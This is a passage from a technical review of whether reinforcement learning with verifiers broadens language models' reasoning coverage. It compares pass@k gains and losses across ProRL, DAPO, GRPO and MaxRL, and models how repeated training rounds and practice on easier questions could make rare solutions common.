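| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 (1B), mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that answers a question correctly with probability 1 in 4,096 has a 37% chance of producing no correct answer in 4,096 samples, so the question can look gained or lost even when that probability hasn't changed. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The differences between gains and losses for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance, but those for ProRL are far too large.

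The second version of ProRL gained 12 more questions than the first and also lost 12 more. With 8,192 samples each, ProRL solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while its starting model solved 28. A separate DAPO run on the same starting model also gives little support to the idea that more training is enough. With 256 samples per olympiad problem, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

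Most of ProRL's gains were outside mathematics, on tasks such as colouring a graph with 20 vertices, solving a pattern puzzle and producing a precisely formatted plan. *The Invisible Leash* gives two explanations: the starting model could often do parts of these tasks but rarely combined them correctly, and on some tasks it failed to use the format the verifier expected. Only the first explanation involves better problem-solving, and the counts don't separate the two.

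After fine-tuning on written solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49 olympiad problems that it had not solved before and failed 25 that it had. Training the same base model with DAPO on the same dataset gained 25 problems and lost 61. Written solutions can show the model an approach it would rarely try, whereas a verifier can only reward an approach after the model tries it.

### Training that increases coverage

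MaxRL, the method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, uses the per-question normalisation described earlier, which gives rare successes more weight than GRPO does. If one of 16 samples is correct, its advantage is +15 under MaxRL and +3.9 under GRPO. If eight are correct, each gets +1 under both methods.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each method for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They then drew 4,096 samples from each model for each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The base model solved 23. The GRPO model also solved 23, including one that the base model had missed, but it missed one that the base model had solved. The MaxRL model solved every problem that either of the others had solved and three more, for a total of 27.

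A perplexity test on those three problems seems to support the idea that their solutions are new. All 15 of the MaxRL model's correct solutions had high perplexity under the base model, much higher than 15 wrong solutions the base model had written. But a model's own samples tend to have low perplexity under that model. A better control would be the MaxRL model's solutions to problems that the base model can solve. If those also have high perplexity, the test has mostly detected a change in writing style.

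It is also unclear whether the trained model really solved the three problems. It answered correctly in 15 of 12,288 samples, or 0.12%, which is about the success rate expected from guessing a number from 0 to 999 at random. The paper doesn't report checking the reasoning. The base model got none right in the same number of tries, so training did change something, but it could have changed which wrong arguments the model makes. Applying the judge from the CoT-pass@k experiments to these 15 solutions would be an easy way to find out.

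The broader results are more convincing. MaxRL raised pass@k above the base model's in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. After 50 passes through GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model had a pass@1,024 of 83.4% with MaxRL and 48.8% with GRPO, although pass@1 was fairly similar (33.2% and 29.3%). At least some of the lost coverage in other studies may therefore come from the training objective rather than being an unavoidable result of learning from a verifier.

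Whether RL raises pass@32 also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint on written solutions before applying GRPO, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and GRPO then slightly lowered it.

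Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the fine-tuning stage, but the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. Fine-tuning had already produced most of the gain in coverage, which left less for GRPO to add. Fine-tuning alone reached a higher pass@32 than GRPO when it used about 23 written solutions per problem instead of one.

The experiment also provides little evidence about solutions that the base model almost never samples, because Bansal and colleagues drew only 32 samples per question. If the base model has a 2% chance of solving a question on each sample, its pass@32 is 48%. If training raises that chance to 18%, pass@32 rises to 99.8%, although the base model would almost certainly have solved the question with a few hundred samples. The gains were weaker on the harder MATH problems. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints did not improve, and the reported results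 exclude them.

### Repeated rounds on the same question

Suppose the correct answer to a training question has a probability of 0.001. Each round of training uses a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty with β = 1 that refers to the previous round's policy. By the formula for the optimal policy, each round then multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e. After n rounds,

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=e^{\,n}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

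| Round | Success probability | Chance that eight samples include a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 4 | 5% | 35% |
| 5 | 13% | 67% |
| 7 | 52% | 99.7% |

Seven rounds raise the policy's probability of giving the answer from 0.1% to about 50%. If the penalty were always measured against the base model, that probability would never exceed 0.27%, so ProRL's updates to the reference model could matter.

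The calculation assumes that training uses the exact expected reward. In practice, a round changes nothing if every sample is wrong, so repeated rounds can make a rare success common only after the policy first samples it. If the chance of success starts at one in a thousand and each round draws eight samples, it takes about 125 rounds on average to sample a correct answer. If the chance starts at one in a million, it takes about 125,000.

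Large training runs rarely sample a question often enough to find an answer the base model almost never produces. The MaxRL run on Qwen3-4B-Base went through its 50,000 problems about five times with 16 samples each, or roughly 80 samples per problem. If an answer has probability 0.001 per sample, 80 samples have about an 8% chance of including it. Drawing 4,096 samples from the base model searches a single question much more thoroughly than the training did, and models don't normally train on the benchmark questions at all.

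Repeated rounds can still strengthen a rare approach that works on many questions. Each step of the MaxRL run used 4,096 samples, so a way of starting a solution that has a probability of 0.001 on every question would appear about four times per step. If it tends to lead to correct answers, the updates will make it more common on every question.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to testing the sampling condition separately, in an image-classification experiment that varied the number of guesses per image. An untrained network had to pick one of 1,000 labels, so its success rate began at about 0.001. With at least 1,024 guesses per image, MaxRL learned about as well as ordinary training on the correct labels. REINFORCE made almost no progress even with many guesses, so finding a success is not enough if the update gives it too little weight. The experiment doesn't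 isolate the effect of repeated sampling on a single question, though, because learning from one image also helps with others.

### Skills learned on easier questions

Training on easier questions can help with a question that never produces a correct sample. Suppose a solution needs ten independent steps, and the policy gets each one right half the time. It then solves the question with probability

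$$0.5^{10}\approx 0.001 .$$

An easier question might need only two of these steps. The policy solves it 25% of the time, and a group of eight samples includes a correct answer 90% of the time, so most groups provide a reward to train on. If practice on many such questions raises the success rate of every step to 90%, the policy can solve the ten-step question 35% of the time, even if that question never produced a reward during training.

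The effect grows with the length of the solution. For a 20-step solution, the success probability rises from about one in a million to 12%. The trained model would usually find a correct solution within ten tries, but no test described here drew enough samples to find one with the base model.

However, the easier questions must cover every step. If nine steps each improve to a 90% success rate but the tenth appears in no easier question and stays at 0.1%, the whole solution succeeds only about 0.04% of the time.

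The two mechanisms can also work together. If practice raises the success probability of each step only to 70%, the ten-step question has a success probability of 2.8%. A group of eight samples then includes a correct solution about one time in five, up from less than one time in a hundred at the start. Repeated rounds of training on the question itself can then raise its success probability further.

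A maze experiment with MaxRL comes close to isolating transfer. A small network trained on 640,000 draws from a set of one million mazes, so it could rarely practise on the same maze twice. On new mazes, its success rate in one try was 84.4%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained with GRPO. Repeated rounds on individual mazes can't explain this. But the mazes were all the same size and came from the same generator, and the experiment doesn't separate out the mazes that the starting network failed to solve in many tries.

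Kim and colleagues' results by difficulty are a more direct test on mathematics. Accuracy rose by only half a percentage point on the training questions that the base model never solved in 256 tries, so practice on easier questions evidently didn't teach the model enough of the steps it was missing.

The pretraining data may determine whether those steps are available. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining made the later gain from GRPO on MATH substantially larger. A model four times the size, trained on the original data, was more accurate before and after GRPO, but its gain was not much larger.
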